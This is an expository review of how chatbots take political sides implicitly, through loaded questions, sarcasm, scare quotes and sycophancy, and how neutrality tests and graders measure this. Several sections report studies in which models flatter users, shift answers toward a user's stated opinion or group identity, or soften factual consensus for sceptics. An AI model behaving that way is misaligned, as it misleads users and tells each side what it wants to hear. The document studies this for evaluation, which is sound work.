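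*Stance Taking in News Interviews* (Haddington, 2004) shows how a series of small choices can amount to a stance. In December 2001, on the CNN programme *Crossfire*, Paul Begala asked Frank Gaffney, a former defence official, about a new tape from Osama bin Laden. Begala reported that the president's national security adviser had warned the networks not to broadcast such tapes, partly because they might contain coded messages. He mentioned, quickly and almost casually, that the government had held some of the tapes for eight weeks and employed the world's best cryptographers. Then he asked whether there was the "slightest shred of evidence" that the adviser was right.

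Begala attributed the warning to the adviser, stated two apparent facts and asked a yes-or-no question, without ever saying that she was wrong. But "slightest" and "shred" favour the answer "no", and the remark about cryptographers supplies a reason for it. Haddington calls this setting up a position for the guest. A plain "no" would have put Gaffney publicly at odds with a senior official a few months after the attacks of 11 September. He observed that nothing had been blown up so far, said that "you might deduce from that, no", and then argued that cryptography wasn't the issue. He gave the answer that the question favoured without presenting it as his own opinion.

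Haddington's version of Du Bois's triangle puts the interviewer's evaluation of the object in brackets, because interviewers usually don't evaluate it explicitly but may do so implicitly through their wording. Many chatbot answers would fit the same description.

The signs of resistance to such a position also vary between languages. *The expression of non-alignment in British and German political interviews* compares 12 interviews with the losers of Britain's 1997 election and Germany's 1998 election. The British and German politicians argued in almost identical ways but differed significantly in how they declined to go along with the interviewer. A tester working in several languages therefore can't just translate a list of English phrases.

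### One interviewer and two guests

An interviewer's favouritism is easier to see when both sides are interviewed together. *Disagreements and third parties* (Clayman, 2002) examines a 1985 discussion of genetic engineering on the CBS programme *Face the Nation*. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, introduced Jeremy Rifkin as an author and opponent of the technology, and Alexander Capron as the former director of a presidential commission on bioethics.

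When Rifkin denied that he opposed the medical research under discussion, Stahl asked whether he hadn't sponsored a programme to stop all of it. When Capron said that a new cancer drug depended on genetic engineering, she said "Yeah" and turned his point into another negative question for Rifkin, asking whether he wasn't cutting people off from cures. Later Rifkin called for a careful look at the long-term effects on the environment. Stahl turned to Capron with a broad smile and asked, "Have we not done that?" Capron took his rebuttal from her question, beginning his answer with "We have done that."

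The two sides also faced different standards of proof. When Rifkin warned that an engineered microbe might disrupt rainfall, Stahl objected that he didn't know that. Rifkin said his opponents didn't know either, and Stahl replied, "But they say it won't."

Many of these questions would pass as tough journalism on their own. Comparing what she asked the two men reveals the slant, and paired prompts rely on the same reasoning. But Clayman warns that unequal questioning doesn't prove favouritism. A guest who evades questions or gets facts wrong deserves harder ones, just as a claim with weaker evidence deserves more hedges. He also chose this interview because it was unusual, so it can't show how often interviewers behave this way.

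Unlike guests who share a studio, the tenant and her landlord talk to the chatbot separately, and neither can see what it asked the other. Only someone with both transcripts can make Clayman's comparison.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

Chatbots ask questions to clarify a request, to offer more help at the end of an answer, or to make a user think, as a Socratic tutor does. Each invented question in this table that favours the cap has a counterpart against it.

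| Purpose | Favours the cap | Opposes the cap | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | "Do you want to know how soon a cap could end these increases?" | "Do you want to know how many flats a cap would cost the city?" | "Do you mean a cap on all rents, or on increases for current tenants?" |
| Closing | "Isn't it time the council put tenants first?" | "Isn't it time the council left builders alone?" | "Would you like more detail on each side's evidence?" |
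| Socratic | "What happens to a family that can't pay the next increase?" | "What happens to a building when its owner can't pay for repairs?" | Both questions together |

The slanted clarifying questions rely on presuppositions, one that a cap could end the increases and the other that it would leave the city with fewer flats. The slanted closing questions are worded to encourage a yes. A grader who knows what to look for can find fault with all four.

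The Socratic questions are harder to judge. Both are fair, and a good tutor might ask either. Whether they take a side depends on which user gets which question. The tutor challenges both users if it asks the tenant about repairs and the landlord about the family, and goes easy on both if it swaps the questions. If it asks both users about repairs, it challenges the tenant and helps the landlord, much as Stahl's questions helped Capron.

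A tester can put a number on this by giving the chatbot two scripted users, one for the cap and one against:

challenge gap = c(tenant) − c(landlord)

Here c is the share of the chatbot's questions that challenge the user's view. If six of eight questions challenge the tenant and two of eight challenge the landlord, the gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the chatbot is much harder on supporters of the cap. To meet Clayman's objection, the tester has to write the two scripts as mirror images, with arguments of similar quality and the same number of mistakes, so that neither user deserves tougher treatment. The gap doesn't measure how often the chatbot challenges users overall. It is zero both for a tutor who challenges everyone equally and for one who challenges no one.

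Testers can't rely on grammar to decide which questions are challenges. Heritage's method suggests looking at how people respond instead. A tester could show each question to several readers, ask them to reply as the user would, and count how many supply information and how many argue back. If most argue back, as Clinton did, the question is acting as a claim.

### What a sarcastic speaker does

Sarcasm is irony at someone's expense. The traditional explanation of irony, that speakers mean the opposite of what they say, fits the sarcastic reply poorly. The literal opposite of the reply is that some things get flats built better than telling builders what they may charge. Most supporters of a cap would happily accept that, since they want a cap for other reasons. The reply conveys the much stronger claim that a cap would put builders off and that anyone who can't see this is foolish.

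Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed a different explanation in 1981. On their echoic account, an ironic speaker echoes a thought he or she attributes to other people and shows contempt or amusement toward it. The chatbot's sarcastic reply echoes the belief that price limits encourage building. The tenant never said that; she complained about three increases in two years and asked about a cap. The chatbot has attributed a silly opinion to her side and ridiculed it, which is a kind of misrepresentation.

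The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that irony is a form of pretence. The speaker plays a foolish person talking to an equally foolish listener, and expects the real audience to see through the act. In the sarcastic reply, the chatbot plays a naive campaigner. This account explains particularly well how sarcasm divides an audience, because some listeners share in the joke while others miss it or realise they are its target.

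The effect is clearest in comparison with a plain sentence that has a similar message. Suppose a chatbot could send either of these replies to the tenant or to a landlord who has just complained about caps.

| | "A cap would discourage building." | "Nothing gets new flats built like telling builders what they may charge." |
|---|---|---|
| Literal evaluation of a cap | Negative | Positive |
| Intended evaluation | Negative | Negative |
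| Alignment with the landlord | Agrees with him | Agrees with him and shares a joke about the other side |
| Alignment with the tenant | Disagrees with her | Disagrees with her and makes her side the joke |

The sarcastic reply's intended evaluation is the opposite of its literal one. The sarcasm also aligns the chatbot more closely with the landlord than the plain sentence does, because it leaves him to supply the real argument himself and so treats him as someone who already knows better. A test that scored only evaluation could accurately record both replies as equally opposed to the cap but miss most of what the sarcasm adds.

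A grader would look for different evidence under each of the two theories. On the echoic account, the grader should look for the opinion being echoed, in the user's message or in a familiar slogan. On the pretence account, a sudden change of voice, such as enthusiasm that doesn't fit the rest of the answer, is a better clue. Either way, the grader needs to see the whole conversation, and a list of suspicious words won't help much.

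### Scare quotes

Scare quotes distance a writer from a phrase, roughly as sarcasm distances a writer from a whole sentence. In "The council's plan for 'fair' rents would limit increases to 3 per cent a year", the writer makes a literal claim about the plan and distances themselves only from "fair", the word its supporters use.

Putting a loaded word in quotation marks is milder than sarcasm but more ambiguous, because the marks can also show an exact quotation, an official title or a term that readers may not know. Interviewers can avoid this ambiguity in speech by naming the person responsible for the word just before they use it. Clayman quotes a journalist who asked about black South African leaders whom others branded, "as the Ambassador said", collaborators. A chatbot can do the same by writing "what the council calls fair rents".

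Scare quotes can be fair if a writer applies them to both sides' slogans. A tester should check whether a chatbot that puts "fair rents" in quotation marks does the same with "property rights". One instance proves little, but a consistent difference over many answers would be good evidence of a slant.

Testers have paid more attention to scare quotes than to questions or sarcasm. OpenAI's grader penalises scare quotes that dismiss the user's own words, and Phan and colleagues include scare quotes among the 38 techniques they list for their grader. Theirs is the most detailed list used in the neutrality tests, but it has no entry for questions as such or for sarcasm. Its entry on presupposition would not cover "Isn't it time the council left builders alone?", which persuades mainly by favouring the answer yes. Testers may have focused on scare quotes partly because software can find every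 quotation mark, while English has no punctuation mark for sarcasm.

### How well models recognise what speakers leave unsaid

A grader model can score these devices only if it notices them. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CUE-Bench, a large Chinese test of this ability. It contains 51,823 texts with their context, from conversations, social media comments, customer service and other sources. Each text has one label for the feeling its words express and another for the feeling the speaker implies. Each label can be positive, neutral or negative, which gives nine combinations that the researchers call affective stances. A negative feeling implied through positive wording is "sarcastic negative", and one implied through neutral wording is "veiled negative".

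Zheng and colleagues tested six models. When they asked only for the stance, the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was right 49 per cent of the time. When they had the models work out the expressed feeling and then the implied one, GLM-5.1 improved from 42 to 55 per cent, the highest score in the study. The six models included small and inexpensive ones but not the strongest of 2026, so a stronger grader might score considerably higher.

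People also disagree about these texts, which is part of the difficulty. Three experts relabelled 300 of them, and their agreement on the nine stances was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model that scores 55 per cent is therefore being marked against labels that are themselves uncertain.

Veiled negatives caused the most trouble. The researchers audited 1,500 texts on which two models had disagreed. For 62 per cent of the veiled negatives in that sample, GPT either changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options or disagreed with the human reviewers. The error rate on ordinary texts is presumably lower, since these were difficult ones. But the problem matters for neutrality tests, because a polite assistant is more likely to write neutrally worded sentences with a negative implication than to joke.

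A perfect score on CUE-Bench wouldn't be enough to grade political answers. A grader has to identify both a hidden feeling and its target, and the benchmark's labels cover only the feeling. The loaded question and the sarcastic reply both hide a negative feeling, but the question targets landlords and the reply targets rent caps, so they take opposite sides.

A chatbot that speaks aloud can also convey a stance through its tone. *StanceBench* (Wang, Thebaud and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well five models judge tone in recorded conversations. The speakers, mostly actors, played assigned roles such as "warm", "aloof", "honest" or "devious". The test doesn't cover sarcasm or politics, but it includes speakers whose words and intentions differ.

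The main measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen recording from the positive role than to one from the negative role. A model that guesses scores 0.5. The five models scored between 0.87 and 0.96 for telling compassionate speakers from callous ones. They scored between 0.50 and 0.72 for telling sincere speakers from manipulative ones, the lowest range of the six qualities they judged from one speaker alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that honesty depends on consistency over a whole conversation, which a short clip can't show. The actors' instructions also served as the correct answers, so an actor who played a devious customer convincingly would have lowered the model's score.

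Tone of voice helped one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni. When the researchers gave it written transcripts instead of recordings, its score for sincerity fell from 0.71 to 0.63 and its score for warmth fell from 0.74 to 0.69. A tester who grades a talking chatbot from transcripts will probably miss some of this information.

### Whether chatbots do this often enough to matter

Sceptics can reply that a neutrality test loses almost nothing by ignoring mockery and accusing questions if an assistant hardly ever produces them. Companies train their assistants to be polite, and a polite assistant has little reason to use either.

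This is probably right about sarcasm in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models rarely dismissed a user's viewpoint, and ridicule of the user would have counted as dismissal. But that finding is for older models and doesn't cover jokes mocking someone the user already dislikes. Neither the other neutrality tests nor Bakhshi's score for rhetoric counts sarcasm or loaded questions separately.

Counting sarcastic answers would be straightforward, but it would take a large sample. If a tester reads *n* randomly chosen answers and finds no sarcasm, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. With 500 answers, that limit is 0.6 per cent. A chatbot that gives a million political answers a day could still give up to 6,000 sarcastic ones.

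The sceptics' case is weaker for questions, because chatbots routinely end their answers with one. These closing questions are seldom hostile, but they can favour a side. Suppose a chatbot gives the tenant and the landlord the same balanced summary, then asks the tenant, "Would you like help writing to your councillor in support of a cap?" and asks the landlord, "Would you like to read more about how caps help tenants?" A grader who looks only at the arguments in the summaries will miss that the chatbot offered to help only the tenant make their case.

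Role-play is the most likely exception to the rule that assistants don't mock people. Users ask chatbots for comic monologues, campaign speeches and angry posts, which often depend on loaded questions and sarcasm. As with a letter written for a tenant to sign, the chatbot's neutrality depends on whether it would serve a landlord equally well. A tester can request one sarcastic post about the tenants' union and another about the landlords' association, and compare them. Just counting sarcastic posts would miss the difference if the first was savage and the second was gentle teasing. Readers from the two sides are probably the best judges of how harsh each joke is.

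A company can also give its chatbot a sarcastic personality. The tenant who asks about rent caps then hasn't requested a joke, especially not one about tenants. The company chose the sarcasm, so it can't hold the user responsible for it. It should run its neutrality tests with the personality switched on, because customers won't be using the polite version.

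## Whether agreeing with the user counts as taking a side

A chatbot can take sides without mocking anyone, by agreeing with the user. If it agrees with both a tenant and her landlord in separate conversations, it favours neither overall. But it has still sided with the user in each conversation, and neither user knows what it told the other.

It is debatable whether sycophancy is a form of political bias. Someone who worries that chatbots will swing an election may not mind if a chatbot agrees with users on opposite sides, because the two replies cancel out. But in Du Bois's account, moving toward another speaker's stance is part of taking one, so the chatbot has taken two stances, each with a different user.

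### Separating flattery from a lean

The two complaints concern different quantities, and a tester can measure both. Here is an invented way to do it. Score how far a chatbot agrees with a user on side A and with a user on side B, from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement), and call the scores a and b:

sycophancy = (a + b) / 2

side-taking = (a − b) / 2

If the tenant gets 0.6 and the landlord gets 0.2, sycophancy is 0.4 and side-taking is 0.2. The chatbot flatters both users and also leans a little toward the cap. A chatbot that agrees completely with both users has a sycophancy score of 1 and a side-taking score of 0. If a chatbot fully supports the cap whichever user it is talking to, the tenant gets 1 and the landlord gets −1, so sycophancy is 0 and side-taking is 1.

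A tester who used only tenants would see 0.6 and might conclude that the chatbot strongly supports the cap. One who used only landlords would see 0.2 and might get the direction wrong, concluding that the chatbot mildly opposes the cap.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, by having a user state a view and, separately, its opposite. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films and disagreed about as often with the reverse, so it had a steady preference for books, though its agreement alone would have looked like flattery. On cats and dogs, tea and coffee, and five other topics, it agreed with both sides, 93 per cent of the time on average. The prompt told the model to act as a friend and not to give a balanced analysis, which probably encouraged agreement.

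Older tests of political sycophancy don't make this separation. In 2023, Perez and colleagues published questions in which a user describes themselves and states a view, and the model then picks an answer from a list. They found that models often chose the answer that matched the user's view, and that training on human ratings could make them do so more often. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches a model to agree.

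Researchers still use these questions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) takes 300 of the political ones, 159 with liberal users and 141 with conservative ones, and reports how often the model's answer differs from the user's. A model that always gave the liberal answer would match 159 of the 300 users, or 53 per cent, and a model that guessed between two options would match about half. The overall rate therefore hardly distinguishes these two models, though separate rates for liberal and conservative users would.

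*Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, changes only the user's nationality. A pair of answers scores +1 if the model moves toward the user's country, −1 if it moves away and 0 otherwise. The model's sycophancy index is the average of these scores. Like half the sum of a and b, it measures flattery but not which country the model favours overall.

### The same question from different people

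Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show how much a model's answers can depend on who the user claims to be. They gave six models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most, and checked which group's answers the models' were closer to. With no information about the user, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That figure rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

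A tester who used only the conservative prompt would therefore have concluded that all six models lean right. But the prompt's wording may have exaggerated the effect. It began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could take as a request for the answer a conservative would give.

A prompt may suggest a particular kind of user even if it includes no user profile. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models chose the Democrats' answer 75 per cent of the time when asked which answer that person wanted to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own assumptions may not describe what drives its answers. But telling the models that the user was an academic changed their results by no more than five percentage points, which fits the idea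 that they had already assumed something similar.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used longer and more natural conversations, 7,500 in total across six systems. In the abortion conversations, a scripted user chatted for several turns, revealed a view, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two grader models rated each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

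GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. On the scale from −1 to +1, its agreement was 0.68 with the liberals and 0.04 with the conservatives, which gives a sycophancy score of 0.36 and a side-taking score of 0.32 toward legal abortion. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.05 and 0.07 with the same groups, respectively, which gives a similar sycophancy score of 0.40 but a side-taking score of 0.59 toward restriction. Grok's figures are less certain because it declined to take a position in 85 per cent of its answers.

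Whether a model declines to take a position can also depend on the user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 took no position with anyone. If a tester scores every refusal as a 5, both models look consistently centrist, although only Gemma treated all users alike. The formulas for a and b don't capture this difference either, so a tester also needs to report how many users on each side got an answer that took a position.

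The formulas also assume that the chatbot flatters both sides equally. If it flatters only one, they count half of that flattery as side-taking. Comparing its answers with those it gives users who state no view helps reveal such an imbalance. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 with these users, so it moved 1.6 points toward strong liberals and 2.0 toward strong conservatives, which is nearly equal. Törnberg and Schimmel found a much larger imbalance, with models moving about eight times as far toward the conservative as toward the progressive. This is probably partly because models already close to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions had little room to move further left.

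### How agreement shows in the text

Conversation analysts distinguish cooperating with what someone is doing from endorsing how they feel about it. In a 2008 study of storytelling, Tanya Stivers called cooperation "alignment" and endorsement "affiliation". A listener who says "mm hm" helps the story along without showing any view of it, while a listener who nods in the middle may be supporting the teller's attitude. Stivers's "affiliation" is therefore closer than her "alignment" to what Du Bois means by alignment.

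A chatbot has to cooperate with the tenant to help her, but it can do so without endorsing her view of landlords. These invented sentences show the difference.

| Sign | Cooperates | Endorses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's terms | "A cap would limit what landlords can charge." | "A cap would finally rein in the landlords." |
| The user's premise | "If you want slower increases, a cap is one option." | "Since somebody has to stop them, a cap is the place to start." |
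| Praise for the question | "Thanks, that gives me enough detail to answer." | "You're asking what the council is afraid to ask." |
| Indignation | "Three increases in two years must be hard to budget for." | "Three increases in two years is a disgrace." |

Ordinary politeness belongs in the middle column. The chatbot could make the same polite remarks to a landlord with a different complaint, so a reader could not infer its position on caps from them.

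Vocabulary and premises can also change the position a model takes. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the models' answers moved 0.74 points on a five-point scale toward the side that uses the term. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna.

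Premises had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. One question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, while its counterpart mentions the contribution to economic growth. But these pairs contained different claims, and a model can accept both without changing its position on policy. The terminology results are therefore better evidence that a model adapts to the user, though even a single term can imply a claim.

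An AI can take a side by sympathizing with a user before the user has asked it anything. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, DeepSeek V4 Flash declined to take a position in about three-quarters of its answers to the direct question. But it had already replied to four statements of the user's view, and its replies to the fourth averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones. A tester who graded only the answers to the direct question would have missed this difference.

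Angrier users may make the problem worse. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who start out hesitant, then blame other people, and finally challenge the chatbot to object. Mainstream chatbots mostly stayed polite, but they failed more often as users became more emotional, sometimes offering empathy instead of moral guidance. This suggests that matching a user's feelings can weaken a chatbot's judgement, but the conversations were about personal conduct, so they don't show whether the same happens in politics.

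People also imply opinions without stating them. In *EMBRACE*, Aldayel and Alokaili (2025) compared replies to stated and implied opinions in 3,623 exchanges about toxic views rather than party politics. Language models agreed more often when the user stated a harmful opinion and were more often neutral when the user implied it. People who replied mostly disagreed, especially with stated opinions.

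The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because many of the human replies came from dialogues written to counter hate speech. Some of the models' agreement may also be only cooperation, since users often put a toxic view inside a request for a story or a joke, and a model can write either without endorsing the view. The contrast between stated and implied opinions still matters for testing, because a chatbot that stays neutral when the tenant hints at her view may agree with her once she states it.

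### Correcting the user

Disagreeing about a fact is different from opposing the user's side. If the tenant says that no city has ever tried a cap, the chatbot can correct her and still write her a strong case for one. Agreeing with a true statement isn't flattery. When Buchan altered the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, it also became about 20 per cent less likely to agree with correct statements, such as "the Earth is round". A developer who simply rewards disagreement could get the same result.

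Questions with factual answers are therefore a useful check on a sycophancy score. In Timoneda's conversations about climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost the same answer, close to the scientific consensus. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when the user had stated no view, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Its answers often accepted that people cause the warming but played down how serious it is.

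A chatbot can still take sides by choosing whom to correct. If it corrects a tenant's mistakes but not a landlord's, the pattern may favour the landlord even if every correction is accurate. A tester can check for this by putting errors of equal size in both users' messages and seeing whether the chatbot corrects both.

### Agreeing with a label

A user's opinion and identity can influence a model separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested 13 models with balanced news items, adding a first-person opinion, a description of the user's political group, both or neither. Graders scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Models whose answers shifted more toward the user's stated opinion tended to shift less toward the views of the user's group (correlation −0.76).

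*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* also found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, moved away from users' stated opinions, so its sycophancy score on that measure would be negative. But it moved strongly toward the view it associated with the user's group. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right. In Du Bois's terms, this is a strange alignment because the model converges with a stance the user has rejected.

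The share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9 per cent to 28 per cent when the user stated an opinion, and to 20 per cent when the user gave only a label, so flattery based on a label may be harder to notice in the text. The graders' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 answers), so the figures for single models are rough.

### Arguments, role-play and politicians' posts

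Users also argue, and *PReSS* tests how steady models' opinions are under that pressure. It presented economic statements from the Political Compass, each one alone, then with an argument for it, then with an argument against it. A language model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. The researchers classed a stance as unstable if it reversed. They found that 52 per cent of stances were unstable among left-leaning models and 42 per cent among right-leaning ones, most of which they had made by retraining left-leaning models.

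Not all of these reversals are flattery. A person who changes sides after hearing a good argument may be reasonable, and *PReSS* also counts a model as unstable if it turns against a statement after being given an argument for that statement. A tester could separate persuasion from flattery by attributing the same argument to the user in one conversation and to a stranger in another. If the model moved further toward the argument when it was attributed to the user, the difference would be deference to the user.

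Longer pressure seems to increase sycophancy. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

A model can become more committed during a conversation without changing sides. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute after a city promises to protect undocumented immigrants. Each scenario had four stages, in which the model reacted to a conflict, weighed its loyalties, named its "non-negotiables" before a deadline and explained what it had sacrificed. Three grader models rated commitment from 0 to 5. Commitment averaged 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 in the role-play, with a peak of 4.75 in the deadline stage.

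Over the same stages, the models' political scores moved by an average of 0.6 points on a 200-point scale, and no model moved by more than 8.5. In Du Bois's terms, the models' positioning changed a great deal while their evaluations barely moved. The increase in commitment is unsurprising because the prompts demanded it. Khetan and Khetan also didn't test each scenario with users on each side, so the steady scores don't show that the models would resist flattery.

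*Whose Side Are You On?* comes closer to that comparison, because its 4,600 social media posts are from both governing and opposition politicians in 23 countries. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any group in the five countries for which the researchers published results, and EuroLLM supported every group more often than it opposed that group. *Whose Side Are You On?* treats both patterns as a general tendency to agree.

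GPT-5.6 Luna behaved differently on Russia. It consistently supported 42 per cent of the opposition's posts and opposed 2 per cent, while for the ruling party it supported 4 per cent and opposed 17 per cent. Subtracting the share opposed from the share supported gives agreement scores of 0.40 for the opposition and −0.13 for the ruling party, so side-taking is about 0.27 toward the opposition and sycophancy about 0.14. These scores are based on real posts, which differ in more than the side they support. A politician who calls for peace is easier to agree with than one who defends an invasion, so an even-handed model could also agree more with the opposition.

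### One neutrality score or two

The case for counting sycophancy as a lack of neutrality is based on the answer each user receives. A tenant who asks a sycophantic AI whether the city should cap rents gets her own opinion back with better arguments. It makes no difference to her that the AI also agrees with a landlord who holds the opposite view.

Flattery can also push a whole public toward one side when users aren't evenly divided. If a share p of the users are on side A, the chatbot's average position toward A is

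average position = side-taking + sycophancy × (2p − 1)

If a chatbot has no lean of its own and a sycophancy of 0.4, and 70 per cent of the people who ask it about rents are tenants, its average position is 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in favour of the rent cap. Its replies would balance out only if the two sides were equal in number.

The argument for scoring flattery separately from political lean is that models also flatter users on nonpolitical topics. All six systems Timoneda tested also moved toward the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. A developer would reduce flattery by changing how the model treats users in general, but would correct a political lean by changing what the model says about issues such as rent caps. A single score wouldn't show which change the model needs. OpenAI already scores escalation of the user's views separately from uneven coverage.

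A chatbot could also improve its combined score by withholding sympathy from a tenant who can't pay her rent, even though that sympathy is only cooperation.

It is better to measure sycophancy and side-taking separately and call a chatbot neutral only if both are small. A tester can still judge single conversations. Ignoring minus signs, sycophancy plus side-taking equals the larger of the two agreement scores, which is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 in the first example. This sum shows how one-sided the chatbot was with the user it treated least neutrally, in this case the tenant.

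## Whether graders can detect implicit side-taking reliably

Sycophancy and side-taking are easy to calculate from scores of how far a chatbot agrees with each user, but assigning those scores is harder. Graders have to judge how strongly a reply like "You're asking what the council is afraid to ask" sides with the tenant, and they may disagree.

Graders may not be able to detect implicit side-taking reliably, which is a serious objection to basing tests on linguistic theory. A linguist who knows Du Bois's work can find a slant in a hedge, a closing question or a slow "yeah". If other graders read the same text and don't find it, the score reflects the linguist more than the chatbot. A cruder test that only asks whether an answer supports rent caps would then be more useful, because graders could agree on the result. Scoring all three of Du Bois's stance acts is worthwhile only if independent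 graders notice the same things and those things are actually in the text.

### Why 85 per cent agreement can mean very little

Suppose two graders read the same 200 pairs of answers and mark each pair as even or asymmetric. Each marks 20 pairs, or 10 per cent, as asymmetric.

| | Grader B: asymmetric | Grader B: even |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: asymmetric | 5 | 15 |
| Grader A: even | 15 | 165 |

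They agree on 170 of the 200 pairs, or 85 per cent. But they would have agreed nearly as often if each had picked 20 pairs at random. Both would then have said "even" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs and "asymmetric" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, which makes 82 per cent in all. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

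A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this example, when one grader calls a pair asymmetric, the other agrees only one time in four.

The preceding numbers are invented, but some real ones are similar. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for its paired prompts, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs (kappa 0.55) and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent (kappa 0.76). Human graders in a similar comparison agreed 85 per cent of the time, so Anthropic describes the models as substantially more consistent than people.

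Whether 85 per cent agreement is good depends on how often the human graders found asymmetry. If they found it in a tenth of the pairs, their kappa was 0.17, as in the example. If they found it in half, their kappa was 0.70. Anthropic warns that most of its pairs are even-handed, and recommends judging model graders against human agreement rather than by the absolute figures. But if the human graders hardly agreed beyond chance, outperforming them is weak evidence that a model grader is reliable.

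Anthropic's graders agreed more closely about whole models than about single pairs. The even-handedness scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models had a correlation of 0.86. Mistakes about single pairs can cancel out in an average, so a grader that is too erratic to judge one answer may still be able to rank models. Averaging doesn't help if the mistakes all favour the same side.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, because kappa can be very low when one category is rare. For the 200 pairs above, AC1 is 0.82. A tester could therefore use kappa to describe the two graders as barely better than chance, or AC1 to describe them as highly reliable. Since asymmetric pairs are both rare and what a neutrality test is meant to find, the tester should publish the whole table, or at least report how often a second grader confirmed the first one's finding.

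### Turning stance theory into labels

Linguists had mostly applied theories of stance-taking by reading a few conversations closely. In *Interactional Stancetaking in Online Forums*, Kiesling, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2018) turned the theory into labels, and annotators rated affect, investment and alignment in 68 Reddit threads. Affect is close to what Du Bois calls evaluation, and investment is close to the part of positioning that concerns commitment.

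Software given only the words people used, without their order, could predict the ratings with moderate accuracy. This is mild evidence that the ratings were consistent, since random ratings would be unpredictable. But such software would do poorly on the sarcastic reply to the tenant, because its individual words are all friendly or neutral.

*Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (2023) applied Du Bois's triangle to a different problem, which is that people often reveal their stance on something without mentioning it. Someone who tweets that they believe in science and wear a mask to protect others probably approves of Anthony Fauci, who advised the American government during the pandemic. The researchers split the "object" corner of the triangle into the object that the text mentions and the target that the tester asks about. They recorded whether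 a stance on the object implied the same stance on the target, the opposite stance or none.

They used this idea to add labels to the tweets from the 2016 SemEval competition:

1. They selected tweets that didn't mention their target.
2. Software extracted the noun phrases from each tweet and filtered out unsuitable ones.
3. Linguistic annotators labelled the tweet's stance toward the objects that these phrases named.
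4. The researchers kept objects whose label was the opposite of the label for the original target. For example, a tweet can favour "unborn children" and oppose legal abortion.

This produced 1,500 additional examples, compared with 2,914 in the original training set. The annotators' kappa was 0.79. The researchers then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, with and without the additional examples. The table shows the model's accuracy as a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

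| Tweets or comments used for testing | Original labels | With added labels |
|---|---|---|
| The five original targets | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Donald Trump | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A wide range of targets | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Covid-19 policies and Fauci | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The large gains on new targets are weak support for scoring three acts. Each original tweet had only one target, so a model could learn to ignore the target and still do well. Such a model would label the tweet about masks as favouring "CD Disk". Giving one tweet two targets with opposite labels makes the model use the target, but a researcher could have come up with this method without Du Bois's theory. The annotators also labelled only evaluation, so their kappa of 0.79 doesn't show that people can agree about positioning or alignment.

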